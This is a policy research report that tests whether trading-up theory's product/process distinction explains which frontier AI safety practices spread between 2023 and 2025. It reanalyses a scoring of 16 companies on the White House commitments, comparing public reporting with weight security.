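# Does the product-process distinction explain which frontier AI safety practices spread between 2023 and 2025?

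## Trading-up theory and the safety practices of frontier AI developers

Trading up happens when standards rise in lax jurisdictions because producers must meet stricter rules to sell in a large market. The political scientist David Vogel set out the idea in *Trading Up* (1995), a book on consumer and environmental regulation. He also called it the California effect, because California's car emission rules were the leading example. The effect works on product standards, which govern the properties of what a firm sells or releases, but works poorly or not at all on process standards, which govern how a firm makes or handles something internally.

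Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of the safety practices they adopted between 2023 and 2025 concern the model that reaches customers, such as filtering harmful output, while others concern the company's own conduct, such as protecting the model's files from theft. If trading-up theory carries over from cars to AI, practices like output filtering should have spread widely, while internal security should have stayed patchy or weakened. Nobody appears to have tested that prediction directly, so any answer relies on older research about trade and on comparisons of AI companies made for other purposes.

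### From the race to the bottom to the California effect

Vogel was arguing against the theory that competition for investment causes a race to the bottom. When capital moves freely across borders, governments that want investment have a reason to make business cheaper, and they can do so by loosening labour or environmental rules. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011), in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, describe three channels for this pressure: governments lower standards to attract foreign capital, domestic firms move to countries with laxer rules, or firms stay and lobby by threatening to leave. If enough governments give in, standards fall everywhere.

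The model came from American federalism. A company could incorporate in any state and do business in all the others, so states competed for the revenue by relaxing their company law. Delaware won, and scholars named the Delaware effect after it, as Vogel and Kagan (2002) recount in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. *Negative and Positive Integration in the Political Economy of European Welfare States* (Scharpf 1995) describes a harsher case. Early in the twentieth century, some American states wanted to restrict child labour in industry, but the Supreme Court did not let them ban or tax goods that children had made in neighbouring states. A state that acted alone would have put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage without changing the goods sold in its shops. According to Scharpf, this competition blocked state action until federal legislation became possible after 1937.

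By contrast, California tightened its limits on car exhaust emissions and could enforce them on carmakers from elsewhere, and most American states soon followed. Holzinger and Sommerer attribute much of this to licensing, because official approval of a car is so expensive that manufacturers want to go through it only once.

Trading-up theory holds that when a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, exporters redesign their goods to keep selling there. Once they have paid for the redesign, they gain if their home government adopts the same rule, because they can make one product in longer runs and because domestic rivals who never sold in the strict market must catch up. Exporters therefore lobby for regulation alongside environmental groups, forming what Vogel and Kagan call a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers.

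Germany in the 1980s shows the last step. Its carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars to the tighter American limits. According to Perkins and Neumayer's *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (2010), this strengthened the German government's case for stricter rules across the European Community. Holzinger and Sommerer report that one large German manufacturer itself proposed compulsory catalytic converters to the environment minister, on condition that the rule covered the whole Community. It wanted to use its technical lead without bearing a cost that foreign competitors avoided.

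In accounts of trading up, companies change what they sell abroad and governments change their laws. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call the first a de facto effect and the second a de jure effect. A study of company practices mostly concerns the de facto effect.

### Why market access favours product rules

Scharpf wrote about the European single market, where the law treated product and process standards differently. The treaties forbade member states to restrict imports from one another but allowed exceptions, for instance to protect health and life. A country with a strict limit on some property of a product could therefore turn away goods that broke the limit. This power affected the bargaining over common rules, because without a common standard each country would keep its own and manufacturers would face the fragmented market that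 all the governments wanted to end. Rich countries wanted a high standard and poor countries a low one, but both preferred either to no common standard. Under certain conditions, countries that wanted more protection could also keep stricter national rules after an agreement, which strengthened their bargaining position and tended to raise the agreed standard.

An importing state cannot make foreign producers follow its process rules by excluding their goods. Steel from a furnace with high sulphur dioxide emissions is the same as steel from a furnace with the most expensive controls, and Scharpf makes the same point about cars from factories with and without paid sick leave. A customs officer cannot tell from the goods which rules the producer followed, and European law gave the importing state no ground to exclude them. The strict country's producers bear the cost of the rule, while foreign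 producers sell in the same market without that cost.

A binding agreement could still have preserved process rules by removing the temptation to undercut. Scharpf thought the poorer members would refuse one. Industrial labour cost about a sixth as much in Portugal as in Germany, and about a quarter as much in Greece, and less productive firms needed low costs to survive. Even a common low standard had little appeal for these countries, because it would have freed their more productive competitors from expensive rules at home. Scharpf ranked each group's preferences from 3 (best) to 1 (worst).

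| Outcome of negotiation | Product rule: rich countries | Product rule: poor countries | Process rule: rich countries | Process rule: poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common high standard | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Common low standard | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Failure to agree on a product rule is the worst outcome for every country, but failure to agree on a process rule is the best outcome for poor countries and the second best for rich ones, so existing differences in process rules are likely to last. Vogel and Kagan cite research by Golub that fits this account. European product standards, such as those for car emissions, rose close to the level of the greener members, while common process standards often only codified what most countries were already doing.

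The trade regime also affects whether standards rise or fall. Holzinger and Sommerer, drawing on earlier work by Holzinger, separate markets where states may exclude goods on health or environmental grounds from markets with mutual recognition, where each state must admit whatever is lawful in another. If states can exclude goods, competition may push product standards up or down, while process standards coexist at different levels. Under mutual recognition, both kinds of standard should fall. So "process standards do not trade up" can mean that they stay where they are or that they fall. This difference matters for AI because a practice that never spread is a different finding from a promise that companies later dropped.

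A government can also restrict imports of a product to change how it is produced, so the line between product and process is not inherent. The European Community once used a ban on fur to press its trading partners over the use of leg-hold traps. Vogel and Kagan report that this changed policy in Canada and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. By contrast, the Community's ban on hormone-treated beef did not make the United States change its rules, even though American farmers lost an important export market, because compliance would have cost too much. A standard spreads abroad when a government can refuse entry to goods that do not meet it and compliance costs little compared with the value of the market. A government can use that power to regulate a process if trade law allows it and if it can find out what producers actually do.

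### The firm's decision rule

Firms decide what to build under the standards that governments negotiate. Siegmann and Anderljung analysed this decision for AI when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. A firm first decides whether to stay in the market with stricter rules. If it stays, it chooses between selling the compliant version everywhere and keeping a second, laxer version for other markets.

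Let *D* be the yearly cost of running a separate version for the lax markets, and let *C* be the yearly cost of meeting the strict standard in those markets, including any sales lost because the compliant product is more expensive or less useful. The firm applies the strict standard everywhere when *D* is greater than *C*.

In this invented example, a carmaker sells 400,000 cars a year in a strict state and 600,000 in lax states. A device that meets the strict state's limit costs $150 per car, and buyers in the lax states will not pay extra for it. A second version of the engine, with its own testing and licensing and shorter production runs, costs $120 million a year.

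- Fitting the device to the 600,000 cars for the lax states costs 600,000 × $150, or $90 million. That is less than $120 million, so the firm builds one clean car for everyone.
- If the lax states bought a million cars, the device would cost $150 million there, and the firm would keep two versions. The break-even point is 800,000 cars.
- The strict state must be worth the trouble. At a profit of $1,000 per car before the device, it brings in $400 million a year. The device costs $60 million there and $90 million elsewhere, so the firm is still $250 million better off than if it left.

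Every car the firm sells in the lax states now carries a $150 device that local rivals leave out. If those states adopted the strict rule, the rivals would have to pay for it too, so the de facto effect gives the firm a reason to lobby for a de jure one. Perkins and Neumayer think this pressure is strong in the real car industry because carmakers often cannot afford to exceed local rules by much. Cleaner engines cost more and need better fuel, so a firm that wants long production runs has reason to ask the government to raise the minimum standard.

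Suppose instead that the strict state regulates factory smoke rather than exhaust fumes, and that a filter costs $30 million a year per plant. The same firm has one plant in the strict state and one in a lax state. Both plants make identical cars under the same licence, so the firm needs no second version and *D* is close to zero. *C* is the $30 million for a filter at the lax plant. Because *D* is less than *C*, the firm leaves the lax plant as it is. The strict state cannot stop that plant's cars at the border, and the firm would save money by moving production out of the strict state.

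The example depends on the firm having two plants. If it had only one, which it could not cheaply duplicate or move, a process rule in that plant's home state would cover every car it made, wherever the car was sold. This is a serious complication for AI because a company may train a model once and serve it worldwide. If a developer secures its only store of model files to satisfy one government, every other government gets the same protection. But the pressure in that case comes from a government's authority over the place where the work happens, and need not involve market access.

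Software also makes the cost of a second version harder to estimate. Siegmann and Anderljung expect high costs where compliance forces a developer to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. Refusals that a developer trains into a model plausibly fit this description. A filter added to a finished model may not, since the company could switch it on for users in one country and off in another. A rule about a pure product feature can therefore still give developers little reason to adopt a single worldwide standard.

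### How the prediction fared in environmental policy

Most of the statistical evidence concerns governments' laws, and it supports only part of the theory. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, followed 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2000. The average policy was in force in 11 percent of the countries in 1970 and 78 percent in 2000. Trade-related policies, whether on products or processes, became more alike than the rest. Yet trade between two countries did not explain how far their policies converged, even for trade-related policies. Binding international rules and membership of international organisations where officials exchange ideas did explain it. Limits on heavy metals in factory waste water fit trading-up theory poorly, because they are process standards that converged and tightened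 without a binding international rule, with Hungary copying Germany's limits.

Holzinger and Sommerer then looked at the direction of change, using 17 numerical standards in the same 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the standard stricter. Adding up their counts by type gives 550 upward moves out of 569 for the six product standards (97 percent) and 229 out of 253 for the eight process standards (91 percent). Process standards changed much less often, about 32 times per standard compared with 95 for product standards. Of the 19 downward moves in product standards, 16 came from a new way of measuring car exhaust, not from a real loosening of the rules. The regressions linked openness to trade, measured by an index of trade barriers and related rules, to upward moves in product standards but not in process standards, as the theory predicts. That link weakened once other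 causes were added to the model, and European Union membership and international agreements explained more. By the end of the period, all six product standards had common European rules, compared with three of the eight process standards.

Perkins and Neumayer thought earlier studies had missed the effect because they measured total trade, which does not show whether a country sells to strict or lax markets. They graded car emission standards in up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4, following the steps of the European limits, and weighted each country's car and parts exports by the strictness of the destination. In the 2008 data, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 90 percent higher odds of a standard one step stricter. The association also held within countries from 1993 to 2008. Foreign investment in the car industry was associated with stricter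 rules in 2008 but not over time, though the investment data over time had many gaps. This is good evidence for trading up in cars, the product where one would most expect it, but it does not test process rules. Within the United States, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the overall cost of states' pollution rules, not just those for cars, from 1977 to 1994 and found that California's example played at best a minor role.

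Trade appears to push product standards up in cases where researchers can trace the trade, but the theory's prediction about process standards is weaker. Those standards also rose, though more slowly, through treaties and imitation. If AI companies' product practices spread further than their process practices, that alone will not show that market access was the cause, because several other explanations would produce the same pattern.

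### Six practices and four dates

This section compares six practices, the first three of which are on the product side. A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models, such as a ban on using them to develop weapons. Content safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful output from a released model. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, limits, safety tests and mitigations. Anyone can read the policy and the card, and a regulator can test the safeguards by asking the model for something it should refuse.

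Weight security means protecting a model's weights, its trained parameters, against theft by outsiders or insiders. A thief with a copy could run the model without the developer's controls. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, and the related safety practice is the set of rules the company applies to that use. A pause commitment is a pledge to stop developing or deploying a model if the developer cannot adequately mitigate stated risks. Developers usually write such pledges into a safety framework, a published policy on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. Scharpf's steel example applies here almost unchanged, because a chatbot gives the same answers whether or not its maker guards the weights well.

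This sorting applies Scharpf's test to AI. It does not come from the trade literature, and some of the practices fit it loosely. A usage policy is more a term of sale than a property of the model. A system card accompanies the product, but much of its content describes tests run inside the company. A pause commitment covers both release, which outsiders can observe, and development, which they mostly cannot.

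Governments began to ask for these practices in quick succession:

- July 2023. The White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to protect model weights and to publish more about their models' capabilities and limits. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.
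- May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds set in advance.
- July 2025. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August.
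- September 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026.

The White House list is a useful starting point for a comparison because the same signatories committed to both a process practice, weight security, and a product practice, public reporting. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that the list did not explain how safety test results should affect a decision to release a model. They also questioned how much force voluntary pledges would have without legislation.

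The White House and Seoul pledges gave no government the power to keep a model off its market. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, so for most of the test period access to the European market could influence developers only if they acted in anticipation. Developers had plenty of warning, since Siegmann and Anderljung had argued in 2022 that the coming European rules could change AI products worldwide. Among the requirements most likely to have that effect, they listed transparency, accuracy, risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Several of these concern a company's conduct as much as its product. When a government makes such conduct a condition of sale, as the European Community did with fur, trading-up theory no longer predicts that the conduct will stay local.

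## What trading-up theory and its rivals each predict

Companies adopted most of the six practices voluntarily, without a government threatening to bar their models from its market. Trading-up theory can apply to these practices only if another incentive replaces market access, most likely customer demand or laws that companies expect.

The White House commitments fit the idea that developers act ahead of expected law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. If expected law drives adoption, developers with many customers in the regulating market should move first, and developers should lose interest if the law stalls. Developers should also adopt any process practices that the law will require.

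Customers can also set conditions. A business that builds on someone else's model may insist on safeguards or documentation, and Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that buyers outside Europe may see compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. But buyers can ask about process too. In Vogel and Kagan's edited volume, Magali Delmas traces the spread of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. World trade rules stop governments from excluding goods on such grounds, but companies may refuse uncertified suppliers, and many did. Firms across Western Europe adopted the standard, as did Japanese and Canadian firms that sold to them. Few American firms did, partly because certification could expose them to lawsuits. Customer demand therefore favours product practices only if customers care more about the model than about how its developer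 works. That is plausible for someone using a chatbot at home, but less so for a bank or a defence ministry.

### Sorting the six practices

The table sorts the practices by whether an outsider could tell from the product alone that its maker had followed the rule (Scharpf's test).

| Practice | Type | What outsiders can check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Product | The text, and some of the enforcement | It governs customers' conduct, not the model's properties |
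| Content safeguards | Product | The model's answers to test requests | Monitoring of users happens inside the company |
| System card | Product (doubtful) | The document, but not the tests behind it | It describes a product but also reports on process |
| Weight security | Process | Very little, unless a theft becomes known | It hardly applies to a model whose weights are public |
| Internal deployment rules | Process | Any published policy, but not the use itself | The same model may later go on sale |
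| Pause commitment | Process (doubtful) | The text, and whether a release goes ahead | It covers release as well as development |

The White House commitment on public reporting shows how a system card mixes product and process practices. Wang and colleagues split that commitment into seven indicators. Four of them (capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses) describe the model. Reports on safety evaluations and adversarial testing describe work inside the company, and a report on societal risks could count as either type. It makes sense to count publishing a card as a product practice and to judge the quality of the testing separately.

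It is fairer to compare adoption of weight security only among developers that keep their weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so security matters only before release. The White House commitment accordingly covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and some of its signatories largely do not develop models. A low adoption rate among all signatories may therefore partly reflect companies that have little to protect.

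### Cost

One rival explanation is that developers adopt cheap practices, whether those practices concern the product or the process. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which argues for regulating frontier AI, predicts that market incentives will make developers underinvest in safety, since other people bear part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a free-rider problem. One developer's carelessness could devastate the industry, so a careful developer pays for protection that its competitors share.

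Suppose eight developers of equal size could each run a security programme for $50 million a year. Each programme would reduce the industry's expected losses by $200 million, shared equally among the eight. A developer acting alone would spend $50 million to save itself $25 million, so it does not act. If all eight acted, each would save $200 million for its $50 million. Now suppose one developer has half the industry's business and would suffer half the losses. Its own programme would save it $100 million, so it will pay for the programme even if nobody else does. On this reasoning, expensive practices should appear at the largest developers first and may not spread to the others.

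Some practices are easy to announce but hard to carry out. A usage policy only has to be written, and a system card takes little extra work once the company has run the tests. Content safeguards take training and staff, and they can drive customers away by refusing harmless requests. Weight security may require new hardware and tighter access rules that slow researchers down. A company that signs a pause commitment gives up almost nothing until the day it applies, when the company could lose its lead by keeping it. The cost explanation therefore predicts that many companies will sign such pledges and that some will back out later.

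Environmental policy gives this explanation some support. Vogel and Kagan cite David Wheeler of the World Bank, who found that air quality had improved in major cities in China, Brazil and Mexico despite decades of freer trade. He argued that this was partly because pollution control cost most firms too little to make them move, which suggests that process rules can survive competition if they are cheap enough.

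### Visibility

Companies may also adopt the practices that outsiders can check, and adopt the rest only on paper. The chemical industry is a well-documented example. During the 1980s, accidents such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all members had to adopt. One of its codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but not by any set amount. Members assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

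In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested two views of self-regulation programmes. On the hopeful view, members shame the laggards, adopt new norms and copy each other's best methods, so conduct improves even without penalties. On the sceptical view, companies join for the reputation and then do little, so the programme becomes a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike.

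The study covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some regressions they improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen progress and might have credited the programme. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

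They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by informed outsiders. Their contrasting case is the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar view. It compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, with three measures blocked because they need a trusted third party to verify companies' claims.

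Adoption on paper can happen even when a large market has leverage. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to accept European environmental law to join the European Union. Diahanna Post, also writing in the volume edited by Vogel and Kagan, found that they changed their official policies but their practice lagged far behind.

The visibility explanation and trading-up theory are hard to tell apart because product practices are mostly visible and process practices are mostly hidden. Exceptions to this pattern help distinguish them. If developers paid for independent security audits and published the results, weight security would become visible but would still be a process practice. The visibility explanation predicts that it would then spread, while trading-up theory gives no reason to expect this.

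Visibility also affects the evidence, because Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published. They note that a company may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons, so a low score for weight security may mean that the company's security is weak or that it has not described it publicly.

### Firm strategy

Dale Murphy of Georgetown University, in a chapter for the same volume, starts from the premise that companies support rules that raise their own value, including rules that hurt competitors more than themselves. Murphy accepts trading-up theory's central distinction and expects process rules to gradually loosen and rules on market access to tighten. He qualifies this by adding that companies whose investments would lose much of their value elsewhere prefer common rules to relocating, and that dominant companies in concentrated industries are the most likely to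 get the rules they want.

Shipping fits the ordinary prediction. An owner can cheaply register a ship under a foreign flag to escape taxes and safety rules, and by 1992 a quarter of the world's major tonnage sailed under such flags. These fleets lost ships at nearly three times the rate of national fleets. But Murphy also describes process rules that became stricter. The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and the dominant producers supported it because they expected to sell the substitutes. American tuna companies wanted their country's dolphin-protection rules to apply to Mexican tuna too, which helped them keep their share of the home market. Large oil companies backed some stricter tanker rules that reduced surplus capacity and burdened independent owners more. Frontier AI, with a handful of leading developers, looks more like the chemical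 industry than like shipping, so a process rule could spread if those developers expected to gain from it.

A company may also hope to forestall regulation. Nash observes that trade associations imposed environmental codes on members in industries that citizens and governments thought unsafe or untrustworthy. If AI companies act for this reason, they should make pledges when legislation looks likely and let them weaken when it looks less likely.

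Some practices help sell a product. In *Keep Raising the Bar*, Matisoff and Noonan (2022) studied LEED, a voluntary, tiered American certification for green buildings. Over time, organisations, especially private firms, spent more to reach the higher tiers. Competition raised standards here without a legal mandate, probably because builders could advertise their tier. A system card can also give a developer something to advertise if it reports impressive capabilities alongside the safety tests.

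Strategy and trading-up theory differ most on weight security. A company that sells access to a private model could lose its main asset if someone stole the weights, so it has a commercial reason to protect them whatever governments do. It may still spend less than would be best for society, because it will weigh its own losses and not the harm a thief could do to others.

### Predictions for each practice

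Most of this work concerns other industries, so the entries below are inferences from its arguments. The trading-up column assumes that customers or expected laws favour product practices.

| Practice | Trading up | Cost | Visibility | Firm strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads as text; enforcement varies | Spreads, since it protects the company's reputation |
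| Content safeguards | Spreads | Uneven, with cheaper filters more common | Spreads where outsiders can test it | Spreads where customers want it; weaker where permissiveness sells |
| System card | Spreads | Spreads, but with thin testing | Spreads; hidden tests vary in quality | Spreads while it advertises the model |
| Weight security | Stays patchy or weakens | Confined to the largest developers | Many promises, uneven practice | Strong at companies with private models |
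| Internal deployment rules | Stays patchy or weakens | Rare if the rules slow research | Rare, or on paper only | Rare unless legislation threatens |
| Pause commitment | Stays patchy or weakens | Many sign; some withdraw when it becomes costly | Spreads as text, with little change in conduct | Spreads under threat of law, then weakens |

Usage policies barely help to distinguish the explanations, since all of them predict wide adoption. Content safeguards are more informative because they are an expensive product practice. If developers everywhere adopted strong safeguards, cost would look less important. Trading-up theory gives companies no reason to make pause commitments in large numbers, so if many companies made them and then retreated, cost or strategy would fit better. If developers with private models had strong weight security and few others did, that would support the strategy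 explanation, though cost predicts something similar if those developers are also the largest.

### Adoption, uniformity and change over time

Trading-up theory is about rising standards. A practice can become more common without companies becoming more alike. *Transnational diffusion*, a text on how norms and policies spread between countries, uses "diffusion" for the spread of adoption and "convergence" for an increase in similarity, which may or may not follow.

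The usual measure of similarity is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average of the companies' squared distances from their average. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

For a yes-or-no practice, count an adopter as 1 and a non-adopter as 0. If a share *p* of companies has adopted it, the average is *p*. Adopters lie 1 − *p* above the average and non-adopters lie *p* below it, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). With 16 companies, the number that signed the White House commitments, this gives:

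| Adopters out of 16 | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Pairs of companies that match | Pairs in which both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 3.87 | 88% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 47% | 23% |
| 15 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 88% | 88% |

A practice with one adopter is exactly as uniform as a practice with fifteen, and more uniform than a practice with eight, so uniformity alone cannot show that a practice has spread. The coefficient of variation distinguishes one adopter from fifteen, but for a yes-or-no practice it falls whenever adoption rises, so it gives no information beyond the adoption rate.

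The last two columns of the table differ only in how they treat two companies that have both adopted nothing. That choice can reverse a result. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, tried both methods on the 40 environmental policies that she also studied with Knill and Sommerer. Similarity rose from 3 percent in 1970 to 65 percent in 2000 when she counted two countries without a policy as different, but fell from 82 to 74 percent when she counted them as alike. She preferred the first method because countries had clearly been adopting more of the same policies.

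When companies are scored on a scale, the coefficient of variation can also mislead because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. Suppose that companies average 80 points for a product practice and 20 for a process practice, with a standard deviation of 10 points for both. The coefficient is 0.125 for the product practice and 0.5 for the process practice, so the process practice looks four times as uneven even though the companies are equally far apart in points. A single outlier can distort the measure too. In Holzinger's data on zinc in waste water, the coefficient rose during the 1990s because of Mexico, although most countries had moved closer together.

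Convergence can also be missed when it happens within separate groups. Using artificial data, Plümper and Schneider (2009) showed that neither the variance nor the coefficient of variation detects convergence within groups that the researcher has not identified. Developers that keep their weights private and those that release them could form such groups. If everyone in the first group tightened security and everyone in the second dropped it, differences across the industry could grow while each group became uniform.

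Convergence is a change over time, so a claim about it needs data from at least two dates. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines the degree of convergence as the fall in the standard deviation between two dates, and its direction as the movement of the average. Suppose that 8 of 16 developers have a practice in 2025. If 2 had it in 2023, the practice is spreading, but if 14 had it, developers are abandoning it. The variance rises from 0.109 to 0.250 in both cases, so the average is needed to tell them apart.

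Two dates are still not enough to establish why companies changed, because a company may have signed a commitment to do something it was already doing or had planned. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did differently because of the commitment.

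## How 16 companies scored on the 2023 White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues released the first comprehensive scoring of companies' records on the White House commitments. It covers 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

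The study splits eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or the search found none. Wang and colleagues counted disclosures up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

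Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If both had scored by coin flip, they would have agreed on about half the pairs, so 75.6 percent is about midway between chance and perfect agreement. That is high enough to trust a contrast between 16 companies and one, but not to rank companies that are a point or two apart.

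### Public reporting and weight security

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all except Apple reported inappropriate uses. Wang and colleagues think market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities, and published benchmark results also serve as advertising.

Only five companies earned any points for weight security through their own disclosures. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two of the three indicators, while Amazon and Google met one. Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, which it mentioned in its safety framework. It missed the point for limiting access to weights because it described access controls in the framework without saying that they applied to the weights.

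The other companies scored zero for different reasons. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Cohere described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection described limits on access to data and code, but neither mentioned weights. IBM and Nvidia sell security services but do not clearly state that they use them to protect their own models. Some of these companies may have had good security that they did not describe in the required terms. Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI had less to protect because they let anyone download the flagship models on which the study judged them.

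The published paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Amazon and Google earned one point each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or 16.7 percent. The higher average also counts three points that the detailed scores give Palantir by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models, which raises the total to 11. But the results section states that eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero and that none got full marks. Both statements are true only if the default points are excluded.

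The lower figure is better because Palantir received its points for having no model weights to secure. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18 percent. The study scored weight security inconsistently. It assessed both Palantir and Scale AI on a platform rather than on a model of their own, but gave Scale AI zero.

### Regrouping the indicators

The table below sorts Wang and colleagues' indicators into product and process. That grouping was added for this report, and the group averages that follow were calculated from their scores. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find harmful behaviour. Provenance tools help people tell whether an AI system made a picture or recording.

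| Commitment | Indicators | Points | Average | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% | Product |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% | Product |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | Process |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% | Process |
| Weight security | 3 | 8 of 48 | 17% | Process |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% | Process |
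| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% | Neither |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% | Neither |

The information-sharing figure is based on the indicator percentages in the published paper; an earlier version had 50 percent. The comparison excludes the last two commitments because they have little to do with how a company builds or releases a model. They cover areas such as protecting children, climate change research and worker training.

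The 92 percent for watermarking is misleading because eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and the study gave each of them all four points by default. Those 32 points are more than half of the 59 awarded. The other eight companies scored 27 out of 32, or 84 percent. Apple lost four of the five missing points and Stability AI lost the other.

Seven indicators fit their group poorly. In the product group, reports on safety evaluations, adversarial testing and societal risks mix product and process, and working with other companies on watermarking standards is something a company does rather than a property of its output. In the process group, a reward scheme for reporting flaws and membership of a forum are both public-facing. The next table shows the averages without these seven indicators.

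| Points counted | Product average | Process average |
|---|---|---|
| All points, including defaults | 74% | 38% |
| No default points | 69% | 37% |
| No default points or doubtful indicators | 80–85% | 30% |
| Only descriptions of the model and weight security | 78–86% | 18% |

The ranges arise because the calculation uses only the public-reporting totals for Adobe, Amazon, Salesforce and Scale AI, not their marks on individual indicators. "Descriptions of the model" means the four indicators on capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses.

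Product practices score well above process practices in every row. Removing the default points narrows the gap from 36 to 32 percentage points, and removing the doubtful indicators widens it to about 50. Trading-up theory predicts this pattern, but the cost and visibility explanations predict much the same.

Scores also varied across the public-reporting indicators. Companies earned roughly 80 percent of the points for describing their models but only 35 to 46 percent for reporting on tests and societal risks. Some of that difference may come from the criteria, which required more detail about safety than about capabilities. Benchmark results were enough to earn the point for capabilities. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety evaluations but did not earn the point for them because they gave no results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

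Companies scored higher on average for public reporting than for weight security, but their scores varied nearly as much. The standard deviation across the 16 companies, counting Palantir as zero for weight security, is 22 percentage points for public reporting and 26 for weight security. Weight security would look more than four times as uneven by the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average, mostly because its average is so low.

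### The gap between Forum members and other companies

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4 percent across all 30 indicators, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The lower average appears to include three points that Palantir received by default for weight security, which raise the average by one percentage point.

Membership itself earned points, because Wang and colleagues credited members with sharing information with other companies and with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Excluding these two indicators for all companies changes the averages to about 73 and 42 percent, so the indicators account for only a small part of the gap.

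Splitting the scores by both membership and type of practice is more informative. The next table, another new calculation, leaves out the default points.

| Companies | Product average | Process average |
|---|---|---|
| Six Forum members | 87% | 68% |
| Ten other companies | 55% | 18% |

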